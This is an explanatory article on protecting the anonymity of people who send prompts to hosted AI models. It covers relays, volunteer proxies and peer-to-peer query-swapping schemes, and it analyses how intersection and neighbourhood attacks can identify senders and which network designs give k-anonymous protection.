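# k-Anonymity of query senders and the privacy of people who use hosted AI models

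## Who sees what when a prompt reaches a hosted model

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on computers that belong to the company offering it (the provider). Users send a question or an instruction (a prompt) over the internet and receive an answer. The provider can therefore read everything its users ask, and in most cases it also knows who they are. Some users would like to prevent the provider from linking their prompts to their identities. One way is to leave the prompt readable but hide the sender in a group of at least k people who could equally well have sent it. Computer scientists call this k-anonymity, a term borrowed from earlier work on publishing medical records.

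People have practical reasons to want anonymity from model providers. Pham, Sheils and colleagues point out in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) that providers use conversations to train later models and to target advertising. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on what might happen to sensitive chats in a lawsuit: "we could be required to produce that."

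### Four routes for one prompt

Suppose a delivery driver asks a hosted model, "I have epilepsy. Do I have to tell my employer?" The prompt contains no name. Anything else the model provider learns about the driver comes from how the prompt arrives. In *ProxyGPT*, Pham, Sheffey and colleagues (2024) divide this information into two kinds. Application-level identity covers email addresses, phone numbers and anything else tied to an account or device. Network-level identity is mainly the IP address, the number used to route the reply back. An internet service provider can usually match it to a subscriber.

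The provider reads the text on all four routes below. The rest varies.

| Route | Name the provider holds | Network address the provider sees | Who else can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own account | The driver's | The driver's | Nobody |
| A relay run by one company | The relay's | The relay's | The relay, which may also see the driver's address |
| A volunteer's account | The volunteer's | The volunteer's | The volunteer, who does not learn who the driver is |
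| An account shared by a household or team | The account holder's | The driver's, or one that the whole household uses | Other members, if they open the chat history |

People normally use hosted models through their own accounts, and this is hard to avoid. Pham and colleagues checked ten popular chatbots in May 2025 and found that three always required a login and the other seven required one for full use. Using a chatbot without logging in withholds the user's name but still reveals their network address. A user can hide the address with Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers so that the destination cannot see where it began, but at the time ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not accept Tor users without a login.

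A relay is a service that forwards many people's prompts to the provider without their names or network addresses. The provider receives the epilepsy question from the relay, along with thousands of unrelated questions. But the relay handles the text and, unless the driver takes further precautions, also sees the driver's network address. Some relays sell credits that people can buy anonymously, which keeps their names out of the relay's records. Users still have to trust the relay not to store or sell their prompts, and they have no formal proof that it doesn't.

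ProxyGPT, a working prototype, replaces the single company with volunteers. The driver sends the prompt over Tor to a volunteer, whose browser submits it under the volunteer's own login and passes the answer back. The volunteer is then a proxy, meaning a user or account that submits someone else's query. The provider sees the volunteer's real name and address, not the driver's. A question about epilepsy therefore appears in the volunteer's history, though the volunteer may not have epilepsy. The volunteer can also read the question, and ProxyGPT lets volunteers run a filter that rejects requests they don't want to submit.

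The shared account is the least studied of the four, and its row in the table is an inference from how accounts generally work. If four members of a household use one login from home, the provider sees one name, one IP address and four people's questions mixed together. If a team shares a login across different phones and offices, the provider may be able to tell its members apart by IP address and device. A business plan that gives each employee a separate login doesn't mix their questions this way, because each login works as an individual account.

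On three of these routes, the driver is one of several people who might have sent the prompt. How much this protects the driver depends on how many people there are and how well the provider can tell them apart. The standard way of counting them was developed for published tables of records.

### k-anonymity in a table of records

In the 1990s the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees held medical data on about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney describes in *k-Anonymity* (2002) how she then bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the medical data also included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six people on the list had the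 same birth date as the state's governor, William Weld, counting Weld himself. Three of the six were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code, so anyone with both files could pick out his medical records.

Those attributes identify a person only in combination, and a set of attributes with this property is called a quasi-identifier. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) gives figures for a list of the same kind with 54,805 voters. Birth date alone was unique for 12% of them, birth date and sex for 29%, and birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69%.

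Their remedy is to make the link ambiguous. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of values of the quasi-identifier that occurs in it occurs in at least k records. One way to get there is generalisation, which replaces exact values with coarser ones. Another is suppression, which leaves values or whole records out. Here are eight invented patients, with ZIP code, birth date and sex as the quasi-identifier:

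| Patient | Before generalisation | After generalisation | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02138, 4 March 1971, F | 0213*, 1970s, F | Migraine |
| 2 | 02139, 19 August 1974, F | 0213*, 1970s, F | Asthma |
| 3 | 02139, 2 November 1978, F | 0213*, 1970s, F | Epilepsy |
| 4 | 02141, 30 January 1983, M | 0214*, 1980s, M | Asthma |
| 5 | 02142, 11 June 1985, M | 0214*, 1980s, M | Back pain |
| 6 | 02142, 7 September 1988, M | 0214*, 1980s, M | Depression |
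| 7 | 02138, 23 May 1962, M | 0213*, 1960s, M | Diabetes |
| 8 | 02139, 16 December 1966, M | 0213*, 1960s, M | Migraine |

Before generalisation, every row is unique, so k is 1. A colleague who knows patient 3's birthday and ZIP code can find out that she has epilepsy. After generalisation, that colleague finds three matching women with three different complaints. The whole table has k = 2 because its smallest group, patients 7 and 8, has two members.

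The definition assumes that whoever publishes the table knows which attributes outsiders could match against other data, an assumption both papers acknowledge is shaky. If the publisher guesses wrong, the real k is smaller than the calculated one. Sweeney also warns that k-anonymity blocks only this kind of matching, not other inferences.

### From records to senders

Von Ahn, Bortz and Hopper (2003), in *k-Anonymous Message Transmission*, applied the idea to communication. A protocol gives its senders k-anonymity if an observer trying to find the sender of a message cannot narrow the search to fewer than k people. Formally, the honest participants fall into groups of at least k, and the observer cannot feasibly compute from what they see which member of a group sent a given message. The observer's best guess is then right with probability of about 1/k. The message need not be secret. In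 their example, Bob sends an anonymous love letter to Eve, the network administrator, who reads every word and watches all the traffic but still does not know that Bob sent it.

Hiding a sender among everybody requires every honest participant to send something whenever anyone has a message, because anyone who stays silent can be ruled out as the sender. Hiding the sender in a group of k people takes much less traffic. Von Ahn and colleagues suggest that even k = 2 would raise reasonable doubt in an American criminal trial if there were no other evidence. But that is a fairly special standard, and a provider filling in an advertising profile can do quite a lot with a guess that is right half the time.

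In the patient table, k counted records, which was the same as counting patients because each patient had one record. For senders, k has to count people. If only five people use a relay, k is at most five, even if the relay forwards a million prompts. A query's anonymity set is everyone who could have sent it, given everything the observer knows. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, developed this vocabulary for people who send messages over a network and noted that it also fits users who query a database. In their 2026 work on prompts, Pham and colleagues apply "anonymity set" to everyone who uses the relay. The narrower sense is more useful here because an observer may be able to rule out most of those users.

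Counting the set is also not enough if some members are much likelier than others. The ProxyGPT paper by Pham and colleagues handles this with a measure called the degree of anonymity. If the observer assigns probability pᵢ to each of n possible senders, the degree is

d = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ n.

The top of the fraction is the observer's uncertainty, and the bottom is the greatest uncertainty possible with n suspects. So d is 1 when all the suspects are equally likely and 0 when the observer is certain who the sender is. (The paper's explanation reverses these two values.) Now suppose there are ten suspects, and the observer gives one a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%. There are still ten possible senders, but d falls to about 0.22, and an observer who picks the most likely one will be right about nine times in ten. This is why k-anonymity for senders has to mean k people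 who are *equally* compatible with what the observer sees.

An observer may also be able to tell that two queries come from the same person. Swanson and Stinson (2011), in *Extended Combinatorial Constructions for Peer-to-peer User-Private Information Retrieval*, call queries linked if their subject matter suggests a common source. Suppose a provider receives three questions, weeks apart and through different proxies, about restoring the bellows of the same rare harmonium. It may reasonably conclude that one person asked all three, even if it has no idea who that person is. In Swanson and Stinson's terms, this user has lost untraceability but still has pseudonymity, because the provider has a profile of the user but not a name. In a chat, the queries are often already linked, since the model needs the earlier turns of a conversation to answer the later ones.

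Naming the author goes beyond linking their queries, and Pham and colleagues treat the two as different attacks. Clustering groups anonymous conversations by author, while attribution tries to determine whether the author is one of the provider's known account holders and, if so, which one. Linking can still lead to naming, because a group of queries contains more clues than any one of them. *Linear spaces and transversal designs* (Stokes and Farràs, 2018) describes the extreme case, in which the linked queries together contain a quasi-identifier. The anonymity set then has one member, regardless of the route the queries took.

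### Hiding the question or hiding the asker

Another line of research hides the question instead. An investor who looks up a share price may not want the database operator to know which share it was. In *Private Information Retrieval* (1998), Chor, Goldreich and colleagues showed that with a single database, keeping the query perfectly secret essentially requires downloading all of it. Storing copies on two separate servers allows other methods. In the simplest, a user who wants bit 5 of the database picks a random set of positions, say {2, 5, 7}, and sends it to the first server. The second server gets the same set with 5 removed, or added if it was absent, so here it gets {2, 7}. Each server replies with one bit indicating whether the number of ones at its positions is odd or even. The replies differ exactly when bit 5 is a one. Each server receives only a random set of positions, which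 reveals nothing about which bit the user wants unless the servers share their sets.

Private information retrieval (PIR) suits search engines badly. In *User-private information retrieval based on a peer-to-peer community*, Domingo-Ferrer, Bras-Amorós and colleagues object that its computation grows in proportion to the size of the database and that the server has to cooperate actively. Hosted models present a further difficulty because the model computes its answer from the text of the prompt, so the text has to reach it in some usable form.

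Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues proposed user-private information retrieval (UPIR), which hides who sent a query but not the query itself. Users submit one another's queries. A user writes a query to an encrypted mailbox, called a communication space, that a few members share. Another member of that mailbox submits the query to the database as if it were their own and writes the answer back. Swanson and Stinson remark that UPIR has little in common with PIR despite its name, and Stinson (2011) compares it to Tor in a lecture. ProxyGPT's volunteers do much the same job as the mailbox members, but they submit queries to a chatbot instead of a database.

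### The observer and the question

Any claim about anonymity depends on who the observer is. From here on, the observer is an honest but curious provider, which answers every prompt correctly and does not tamper with the service, but uses whatever it receives to work out who is asking. Pham and colleagues make this assumption about AI companies. Swanson and Stinson make nearly the same assumption about databases. They specify that the database sees the content of each query and which proxy submitted it, but does not watch the mailboxes or collude with any users.

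Real providers could do more than an honest but curious one. ProxyGPT considers a provider that runs some of the volunteer accounts itself, or hides watermarks in its answers in the hope that users will paste them into their named accounts. Anything an honest but curious provider can find out, a hostile one can find out too, but a scheme that protects users from the first may fail against a provider that cheats.

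People usually send more than one query, and a provider that can link their queries can narrow down who sent them. Sweeney described a similar problem with tables, where two releases of the same data, each with k = 2, can single people out when joined. For senders, let A₁ be the set of people who could have sent the first query, A₂ the set for the second, and so on up to Aₜ. Each set has at least k members, but the sender of all the queries must be in A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₜ, which may have fewer than k. If the system always hides a user in the same group, the intersection is that whole group. Hopper and Vasserman (2006), in *On the Effectiveness of k-Anonymity Against Traffic Analysis and Surveillance*, note that a fixed group protects its members for as long as the participants stay the same. In real networks the groups change as people join, leave and go offline. In a UPIR scheme the set can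 change with every query even when nobody leaves, because it depends on which proxy submitted the query.

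## How a unique set of proxies identifies a sender

In a UPIR scheme, users can pass their queries only to people who share a communication space with them. Each user's queries therefore reach the provider through a limited set of proxies. A provider that knows each user's set can identify the sender from the proxies that submit the queries, and in some networks two queries can be enough.

### The protocol

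Domingo-Ferrer and Bras-Amorós first described their scheme in 2008, and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues expanded it in 2009. Stokes and Farràs give a revised version called P2P UPIR 1 (P2P stands for peer-to-peer). Each communication space is a queue of encrypted messages, and all its members hold the key. Every user regularly goes through these steps:

1. The user picks one of their spaces at random.
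2. The user decrypts the queue and reads each message. If it is a query addressed to them, they remove it, submit it to the provider and add the encrypted answer to the end of the queue. If it is an answer to one of their own queries, they read it and remove it. They leave all other messages alone.
3. If the user has a query of their own, they pick another member of that space at random, address the query to that member and add it to the queue.

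Members of the space can see who is supposed to submit a query, but not who wrote it.

Users run the steps even when they have nothing to ask, because other people's queries may be waiting for them. Someone with r spaces opens each one about once every r runs. A query therefore waits for about r of the proxy's runs before it reaches the provider, and the answer waits for about r of the sender's runs. Because of these delays, queries can reach the provider in a different order than they were written.

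In the 2009 protocol, a space held one message at a time, and whoever opened the space next acted as the proxy and submitted the query. Swanson and Stinson proposed that senders pick their proxies at random instead, and P2P UPIR 1 includes this change.

Stokes and Farràs distinguish a user's real profile, the series of queries the user writes to the spaces, from the apparent profile, the series the provider receives from that user's account. Suppose user U3 is the person restoring the rare harmonium. U3's real profile is full of harmonium questions, but these appear in the apparent profiles of U3's neighbours, because nobody submits their own queries in P2P UPIR 1. U3's own apparent profile contains only other people's questions, perhaps about visas and back pain.

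The provider thus receives every real query, but under the wrong name. Stokes and Farràs compare this to data swapping, which protects published tables by exchanging values between records. A query can move only from its sender to one of the sender's neighbours, and the attack relies on this constraint.

### Who shares a space with whom

The designers of a scheme must decide which users share which spaces. They could put everyone in a single space, but then one leaked key would expose every query. They could also give each pair of users a separate space, but then even 12 users would need 66 keys, and each user would store 11. In a space with only two members, each would also know that any query they hadn't written came from the other.

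Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues used a compromise called a combinatorial configuration, which has v users and b spaces. Each user belongs to r spaces, each space has m members, and no two users share more than one space. Counting the memberships by user and then by space gives vr = bm. Each user has r(m − 1) neighbours, since nobody else appears in two of that user's spaces.

The rule that two users share at most one space protects users from each other. Suppose two spaces had only U1 and U2 in common, and U1 found linked queries from someone else in both. U1 would know that U2 had written them.

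Swanson and Stinson give an example with 12 users and 8 spaces, where r = 2 and m = 3. Here the spaces have the letters A to H:

| User | Spaces | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | A, E | U2, U3, U4, U7 |
| U2 | A, F | U1, U3, U5, U10 |
| U3 | A, G | U1, U2, U8, U11 |
| U4 | B, E | U1, U5, U6, U7 |
| U5 | B, F | U2, U4, U6, U10 |
| U6 | B, H | U4, U5, U9, U12 |
| U7 | C, E | U1, U4, U8, U9 |
| U8 | C, G | U3, U7, U9, U11 |
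| U9 | C, H | U6, U7, U8, U12 |
| U10 | D, F | U2, U5, U11, U12 |
| U11 | D, G | U3, U8, U10, U12 |
| U12 | D, H | U6, U9, U10, U11 |

This network has the structure of a cube. The 12 users are the edges, the 8 spaces are the corners, and two users are neighbours if their edges meet at a corner. All the edges of a cube are alike, so anything true of U3's position is true of every user's.

### Tracing the harmonium questions to U3

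If U2 submits a harmonium question, the provider can tell that it came from one of U2's four neighbours (U1, U3, U5 or U10), but not which one. For a single query, the anonymity set has r(m − 1) = 4 members, and the provider's best guess is right a quarter of the time.

But U3 keeps asking about the harmonium. Each question goes out through U1, U2, U8 or U11, so the provider eventually receives harmonium questions from all four and from nobody else. Only U3 has those four neighbours in the table, so U3 must be the sender. Stokes and Farràs call this a neighbourhood attack. In their terms, the neighbourhood is a quasi-identifier, like Governor Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code.

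It takes about 8.3 questions on average for all four proxies to appear. The first question always uses a new proxy. The second new proxy then takes 4/3 more questions on average, the third takes 4/2 and the last takes 4.

The provider doesn't need to wait that long. In Swanson and Stinson's intersection attack, it lists the possible senders of each linked query and keeps only the people who are on every list. Their example has three queries:

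- U2 submits one, so the sender is U1, U3, U5 or U10.
- U11 submits one, so the sender is U3, U8, U10 or U12.
- U8 submits one, so the sender is U3, U7, U9 or U11.

Only U3 is on all three lists. *User-Private Information Retrieval* (Stinson, 2011) gives the same example for users who may submit their own queries. Each list then has five names instead of four, but U3 is still the only one on all three.

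Three proxies are more than the provider usually needs. U3 has four neighbours, who form six possible pairs:

| Proxies seen | Users who are neighbours of both |
|---|---|
| U1 and U2 | U3 |
| U1 and U8 | U3, U7 |
| U1 and U11 | U3 |
| U2 and U8 | U3 |
| U2 and U11 | U3, U10 |
| U8 and U11 | U3 |

Four of the six pairs of different proxies identify U3. Two linked queries go through different proxies with probability 3/4, so they identify U3 with probability 3/4 × 4/6 = 1/2. Otherwise, the provider sees either the same proxy twice or one of the two ambiguous pairs.

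The ambiguous pairs are U1 with U8 and U2 with U11, and the provider identifies U3 as soon as it has seen a proxy from each pair. Whichever pair the first proxy belongs to, two of the four neighbours are in the other, so each further query has a 1/2 chance of identifying U3. The probability of success is 3/4 after three linked queries and 7/8 after four, and the provider needs three on average. If it waited to see the whole neighbourhood, it would need nearly three times as many.

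The two attacks nevertheless succeed against the same networks, as Stokes and Farràs point out. Being neighbours is mutual, so someone who is on every proxy's list has all of those proxies as neighbours. Once the provider has seen all of U3's neighbours, anyone still on every list has those same four neighbours and no others, because everyone in this network has exactly four. The people left are therefore those who share U3's neighbourhood. If nobody else shares it, only U3 is left, and the only advantage of intersecting the lists along the way is that the provider identifies U3 sooner.

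Similar attacks work on other anonymity systems. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) describes a woman called Alice who blogs anonymously about corruption in her city and uses Tor to hide her connection. An administrator at the local internet provider notes the time of each post and looks up which customers were online. Thousands of people may have been online for any one post, but every customer except Alice will eventually be offline when a post appears.

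### When everyone is a neighbour

One response is to give users more neighbours. If every two users share a space, any user can submit any other user's queries, so a single query rules out almost nobody as its sender. Stokes and Bras-Amorós had earlier recommended networks of this kind, called finite projective planes, because they maximize r(m − 1) for a given number of users. The smallest has seven users and seven spaces, with three users in each space.

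Nobody in this network submits their own queries, so a query submitted by U4 could have come from any of the other six users. Over a long series of linked harmonium questions, however, every user except the sender eventually submits one and is ruled out, which identifies the sender. According to Swanson and Stinson, Stokes and Bras-Amorós noticed this weakness themselves.

The attack is slower here because each new proxy removes only one suspect. With seven users, the provider needs 14.7 linked queries on average to identify the sender. A projective plane with 91 users has ten members in each space and gives everyone 90 neighbours. The provider would then need about 457 linked queries on average, but after 90 it would already have narrowed the list to about 34 suspects on average.

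So r(m − 1) measures how well the network hides a single query. It is also related to how long a sender can keep asking about the same thing before the provider finds them, but it doesn't determine how many possible senders remain at the end. For the projective plane, only one remains unless users sometimes submit their own queries.

Fellow users can make the same inference from inside a space. Gnilke, Greferath and colleagues show in *Improved User-Private Information Retrieval via Finite Geometry* (2018) that when every two users share a space, a single curious member can identify anyone who sends enough linked queries. The curious member watches the space they share with the sender until all but one of the other members have received one of the queries. The remaining member is the sender. In a space with three members, one query is enough. If U1 sees a query in space A addressed to U2,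 and U1 didn't write it, then U3 did.

### Which networks have unique neighbourhoods

Stokes and Farràs prove that three families of configurations give every user a unique neighbourhood. A provider can therefore identify any sender in these configurations who uses P2P UPIR 1 and repeats a rare query often enough.

**Linear spaces** are the networks in which every two users share exactly one space, and they include the projective planes. Each user's neighbourhood consists of all the other users, so no two users have the same neighbourhood.

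**Triangle-free configurations with m above 2.** A triangle is a set of three users who all know one another through three different spaces. Suppose a network has no triangles, but users U and W have the same neighbours. U and W can't be neighbours themselves, because W would then be its own neighbour. Since m is above 2, one of U's spaces contains at least two other users, P and Q, who are also neighbours of W. W must share one space with P and a different one with Q, because P and Q have only one space in common and W isn't in it. But then P, Q and W form a triangle, which contradicts the assumption that there are none, so U and W can't have the same neighbours.

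The condition on m is necessary. Suppose four users are at the corners of a square, and each side is a space whose two members are the users at its ends. The square has no triangles, but users at opposite corners have the same two neighbours.

In a pentagonal geometry, all the users who are not neighbours of a given user belong to one space. The ordinary pentagon, with a user at each corner and a space for each side, is an example because the two corners that don't touch a given corner lie on the side opposite it. No two users U and W have the same neighbourhood. If they are neighbours, W is in U's neighbourhood but not in its own. If they aren't, W shares a space with U's other non-neighbours, who are therefore neighbours of W but not of U.

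The 12-user network is triangle-free, since no three edges of a cube form a triangle. In *Using (0, 1)-geometries for collusion-free P2P-user private information retrieval*, Bras-Amorós, Stokes and Greferath were concerned about two dishonest users who each share a space with the same honest user. If the dishonest pair also shared a third space, they could use it to compare what they had seen. A triangle-free network has no such third space. This protection is fairly weak, because colluding users can email each other, and Swanson and Stinson assume that they can communicate outside the scheme. The drawback is that every user has a unique neighbourhood, which the provider can use to identify them.

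Linear spaces have a similar problem. Designers liked them because they spread each user's queries over as many accounts as possible. Under P2P UPIR 1, however, this leaves the sender as the only person missing from the list. In both cases the designers had improved protection against one threat without checking what a series of linked queries would reveal. Swanson and Stinson say their attack doesn't work on every configuration, because it can't separate two users who could have used exactly the same proxies.

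### What the provider needs to know

To identify the sender, the provider needs the table of who can use which proxy. Without it, the provider would see that U1, U2, U8 and U11 keep asking about a harmonium, but it couldn't tell who their common neighbour was. Swanson and Stinson make the cautious assumption, usual in cryptography, that an attacker knows the scheme's public parameters. Keeping the table secret might help for a time, but every user has to know who else is in their spaces to address queries to them, so parts of the table are spread across the whole community. Stokes and Farràs mention that an adversary could uncover the structure by enrolling users of its own. An honest but curious provider wouldn't do this, but it can probably still tell who belongs to the community, because the members' apparent profiles resemble one another and differ from those of outsiders.

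The provider also has to link the queries correctly. Stokes and Farràs describe the attack for a rare query that a user repeats, either exactly or with small changes, and cite studies showing that people often do this with search engines. The query has to be rare because a common one could have come from many users. If all 12 users ask about tomorrow's weather, the weather questions will come from every account, and the provider can't tell which of them belong together. The same network protects a user who asks only common questions much better than it protects U3.

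Finally, identification requires enough linked queries, and how many depends heavily on the network. The averages above range from three queries in the 12-user network to 457 in the projective plane with 91 users. They assume that senders choose proxies at random each time and that the spaces stay the same throughout the series. Some users will be identifiable after fewer queries than average; in the 12-user network, for example, one in two is identifiable after a second linked query.

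### When the provider links the wrong query

A single error can make a strict intersection fail. Suppose U6 also asks a question about a harmonium, U5 forwards it, and the provider wrongly adds it to U3's series. In the table below, a user's score is the number of queries so far that the user could have sent.

| Query | Actual sender | Proxy | Possible senders | Left after intersection | Score of U3 | Score of U10 |
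|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U3 | U2 | U1, U3, U5, U10 | U1, U3, U5, U10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | U3 | U11 | U3, U8, U10, U12 | U3, U10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | U6 | U5 | U2, U4, U6, U10 | U10 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | U3 | U8 | U3, U7, U9, U11 | Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | U3 | U1 | U2, U3, U4, U7 | Nobody | 4 | 3 |

After three queries, only U10 is left in the intersection, and U10 has never asked about a harmonium. If the provider stopped there, it would record U3's questions under U10. After four queries the intersection is empty, so the provider can tell that something has gone wrong, but not which query to discard. Further queries won't help, because an empty intersection stays empty.

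Using scores fixes this, because the stray query leaves U3 one point lower instead of eliminating U3. U10 leads after the third query, they are tied after the fourth, and U3 leads after the fifth. Nobody else has more than two points.

The provider can turn these scores into probabilities if it can estimate how often it links queries wrongly. Suppose that one link in ten is wrong and that each stray query comes from a random user. If U3 sent the series, each of U3's four neighbours submits any given query with probability 0.9/4 + 0.1/12, or about 0.233. Every other account submits it with probability 0.1/12, or about 0.008. The first figure is 28 times the second, so each extra point makes a candidate 28 times as likely relative to the others. If all 12 users were equally likely at the start, the probability that U3 is the sender is about 96% after the five queries in the table.

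This method has worked on much larger datasets. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, studied how much an attacker would need to know about a Netflix subscriber's viewing to find that person's record in a set of film ratings from 480,189 subscribers, which Netflix had published without names. Their simplest algorithm scores each record by its worst match with what the attacker knows, so one wrong item can rule out the right person, as in a strict intersection. For the Netflix data, they used an algorithm that adds up the matches and gives more weight to obscure films. Given eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates that could be off by 14 days, this algorithm could pick out 99% of the records.

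To avoid naming the wrong person, the algorithm accepts the best candidate only if that candidate leads the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. In the harmonium example, U3 leads by 1 point after five queries and the standard deviation is 0.94, so the algorithm would not yet name anyone. If a sixth question then went out through U8, U3 would have five points against three for the runners-up. That lead of 1.73 standard deviations would be enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the threshold for film ratings, and a provider would have to tune its own. Tolerating errors requires more data, since the provider needs six linked queries in this example, where three correct ones were enough.

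Statistical attacks can cope with far more noise than one wrong link in ten. Danezis, in *Statistical Disclosure Attacks*, considers the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the sender, Alice, and wants to find out whom she writes to. Alice sends her messages through a mix, a server that collects messages from many people and delivers them in one batch. The observer sees everyone who receives a message from a batch, but not which message was Alice's. An earlier attack looked for exact patterns in these sets of recipients, which takes a lot of computation. Danezis instead averages over the batches and subtracts the traffic expected by chance from the other senders. Alice's regular contacts stand out because they receive messages more often than chance would predict.

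His formula gives the number of batches this takes. If Alice has 20 contacts among 20,000 possible recipients, and each batch holds one message from her and 49 unrelated ones, the observer needs about 115 batches to classify a recipient correctly with 95% confidence. A provider could average over proxies in the same way. If one link in ten were wrong, each of U3's neighbours would submit about 23% of the harmonium questions and every other account less than 1%, a difference that would soon be easy to see.

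### When the remaining suspects are not equally likely

Even when every link is correct, some people left on the list may be more likely than others to be the sender. In the system that Wolinsky and colleagues designed, users post to anonymous blogs in rounds, and the observer can see who is online in each round. Suppose a blog belongs to either Ann or Bob, with equal probability, and its owner has nothing to post half of the time. If a round passes without a post while only Ann is online, both remain possible owners. But Ann would have posted half of the time if the blog were hers, so the probability that she owns it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. After five such rounds, it is 1/33.

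P2P UPIR 1 mostly avoids this problem. Every user has the same number of neighbours and picks each of them equally often, so everyone left on the list is equally likely to have used the proxies the provider saw. If the provider has seen U2 and U11 act as proxies, for example, it has no reason to suspect U3 more than U10 unless it knows something else about them, such as their interests.

The 2009 protocol offers less protection because the next person to open a space becomes the proxy. Suppose U1 and U8 check their spaces nine times as often as everyone else. They would then submit most of U3's queries, and U2 and U11 would each submit only about one in ten of the queries U3 leaves in the spaces they share with U3. U10 has no such busy neighbours, so U2 and U11 would each submit about half of the queries U10 leaves in the spaces they share with U10. If two linked queries arrive through U2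 and U11, both U3 and U10 are still possible senders, but U10 is roughly 25 times as likely.

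## Networks in which several users share the same proxies

The provider could identify U3 because nobody else in the 12-user network had the same four neighbours. Since the neighbourhood acts as a quasi-identifier, Stokes and Farràs require each one to be k-anonymous, meaning that at least k users share it. The publisher of a table can make birth dates coarser after collecting them, but a user's neighbourhood depends on who holds which keys, so the designer has to ensure that enough users share each neighbourhood before anyone sends a query.

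### Nine users in three groups

Nine users are enough for a network with k = 3. Geometers call it the Pappus configuration. It has nine spaces with three members each, and each user belongs to three spaces:

| Space | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | U1 | U4 | U7 |
| B | U2 | U5 | U8 |
| C | U3 | U6 | U9 |
| D | U1 | U5 | U9 |
| E | U2 | U6 | U7 |
| F | U3 | U4 | U8 |
| G | U1 | U6 | U8 |
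| H | U2 | U4 | U9 |
| I | U3 | U5 | U7 |

Each user shares exactly one space with every user in the other groups and none with users in their own group. U1, U2 and U3 therefore have the same neighbours, the six users in groups 2 and 3.

Suppose the harmonium restorer is U3 again and uses P2P UPIR 1, in which nobody submits their own queries. If U4 submits the first question, the sender could be any of U4's neighbours, who are the six users in groups 1 and 3. If U5 submits the next one, the provider learns nothing more, because U5 has the same neighbours as U4. A question through U7 narrows the list to U1, U2 and U3, because U7's neighbours are the users in groups 1 and 2, and only those three are also neighbours of U4. Further questions can't shorten the list, because all of U3's possible proxies are also neighbours of U1 and U2.

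After the first question, each new one has a 1/2 chance of going through the group that the provider hasn't yet seen, so the list shrinks to three names after three questions on average. More questions wouldn't shorten it further, whereas in the 12-user network the provider could identify U3 after three questions on average.

### Why more queries don't help the provider

Stokes and Farràs prove the general result as their Proposition 9. It applies to users who follow P2P UPIR 1 in a configuration with k-anonymous neighbourhoods. The provider may be able to link a user's queries by their content, but no linked series may contain a quasi-identifier that points to its author. Under these conditions, every linked series has at least k possible senders. The proof is short:

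1. Only the sender's neighbours submit the sender's queries, so every proxy in the series belongs to the sender's neighbourhood.
2. The provider can rule out a user only if some proxy in the series is not that user's neighbour.
3. At least k users, including the sender, have exactly the sender's neighbourhood. Every proxy in the series is a neighbour of all of them.
4. The provider therefore can't rule out any of these k users, however long the series is.

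The k users are also equally likely to have produced the series, because each of them picks every neighbour with the same probability.

If the provider can't link the queries at all, each query keeps its full anonymity set of r(m − 1) users, which is six in the Pappus network.

The guarantee weakens if members of the anonymity set talk to the provider. If U1 and U2 both convinced the provider that they had never asked about a harmonium, only U3 could have sent the query. In general, k − 1 members can expose the remaining one, which is a reason to want a large k.

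### Transversal designs and what they cost

In a network based on a transversal design, the users form m groups of k. Each space has one member from each group, and any two users from different groups share exactly one space. Everyone in a group therefore has the same neighbours, which are all the users outside it. The Pappus configuration is a small transversal design.

With three groups, such a network is easy to build for any k. Each group has k users, numbered from 0 to k − 1. Every pair of a user a from group 1 and a user b from group 2 has its own space, which also includes the user from group 3 whose number is the remainder when a + b is divided by k. Any two members of a space determine the third, so no two users from different groups share more than one space. The network has k² spaces, one for each pair of a and b.

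For k = 100, this means 300 users and 10,000 spaces, with 100 keys for each user. No design can use fewer keys per user, because Stokes and Farràs prove that k-anonymous neighbourhoods require each user to belong to at least k spaces. Suppose Q is a neighbour of P. At least k users have the same neighbourhood as P, so Q is a neighbour of all of them. No two of these users can share a space, because each would then be in the other's neighbourhood, which is also their own, and no user is in their own neighbourhood. Q must therefore share a different space with each of them.

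Many spaces also make the service slow, because queries and answers both wait longer as r grows. If everyone ran the protocol once a minute, an answer would take about six minutes in the Pappus network and more than three hours with k = 100. Users could open several spaces in each run, but that would mean more work for them.

Larger spaces let the same number of keys serve more users. A transversal design with k = 101 has 10,201 spaces, regardless of their size. With three members per space, it serves 303 users. With 101 members per space, it serves 10,201, but 100 other people can read anything a user posts.

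Some networks with k-anonymous neighbourhoods are not transversal designs. Stokes and Farràs give an example with 36 users and 72 spaces, where each user has six spaces and 12 neighbours, but k is only 3. A transversal design for 36 users with spaces of the same size has k = 12 and gives each user 24 neighbours, so it protects both linked and unlinked queries better. However, it needs 144 spaces, twice as many.

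### Letting senders submit some of their own queries

In networks where every two users share a space, a person who sends questions about the harmonium stands out as the only user who never submits one. The remedy is self-submission, in which senders submit some of their own queries. It works only if they do so at the right rate.

Let x be the probability that a sender submits a given query personally. With probability 1 − x, the sender instead picks one of r spaces and then one of the m − 1 other members. Each neighbour therefore submits the query with probability (1 − x)/(r(m − 1)). For the sender to blend in, this has to equal x:

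x = (1 − x)/(r(m − 1)), which gives x = 1/(r(m − 1) + 1).

The denominator is the size of the closed neighbourhood, which is the sender plus the neighbours. The seven-user projective plane from the previous section (the Fano plane) has r = 3 and m = 3, so each user should submit one in seven of their own queries themselves. Each of the other six users then submits 6/7 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/7 of the sender's queries, so all seven accounts receive equal shares.

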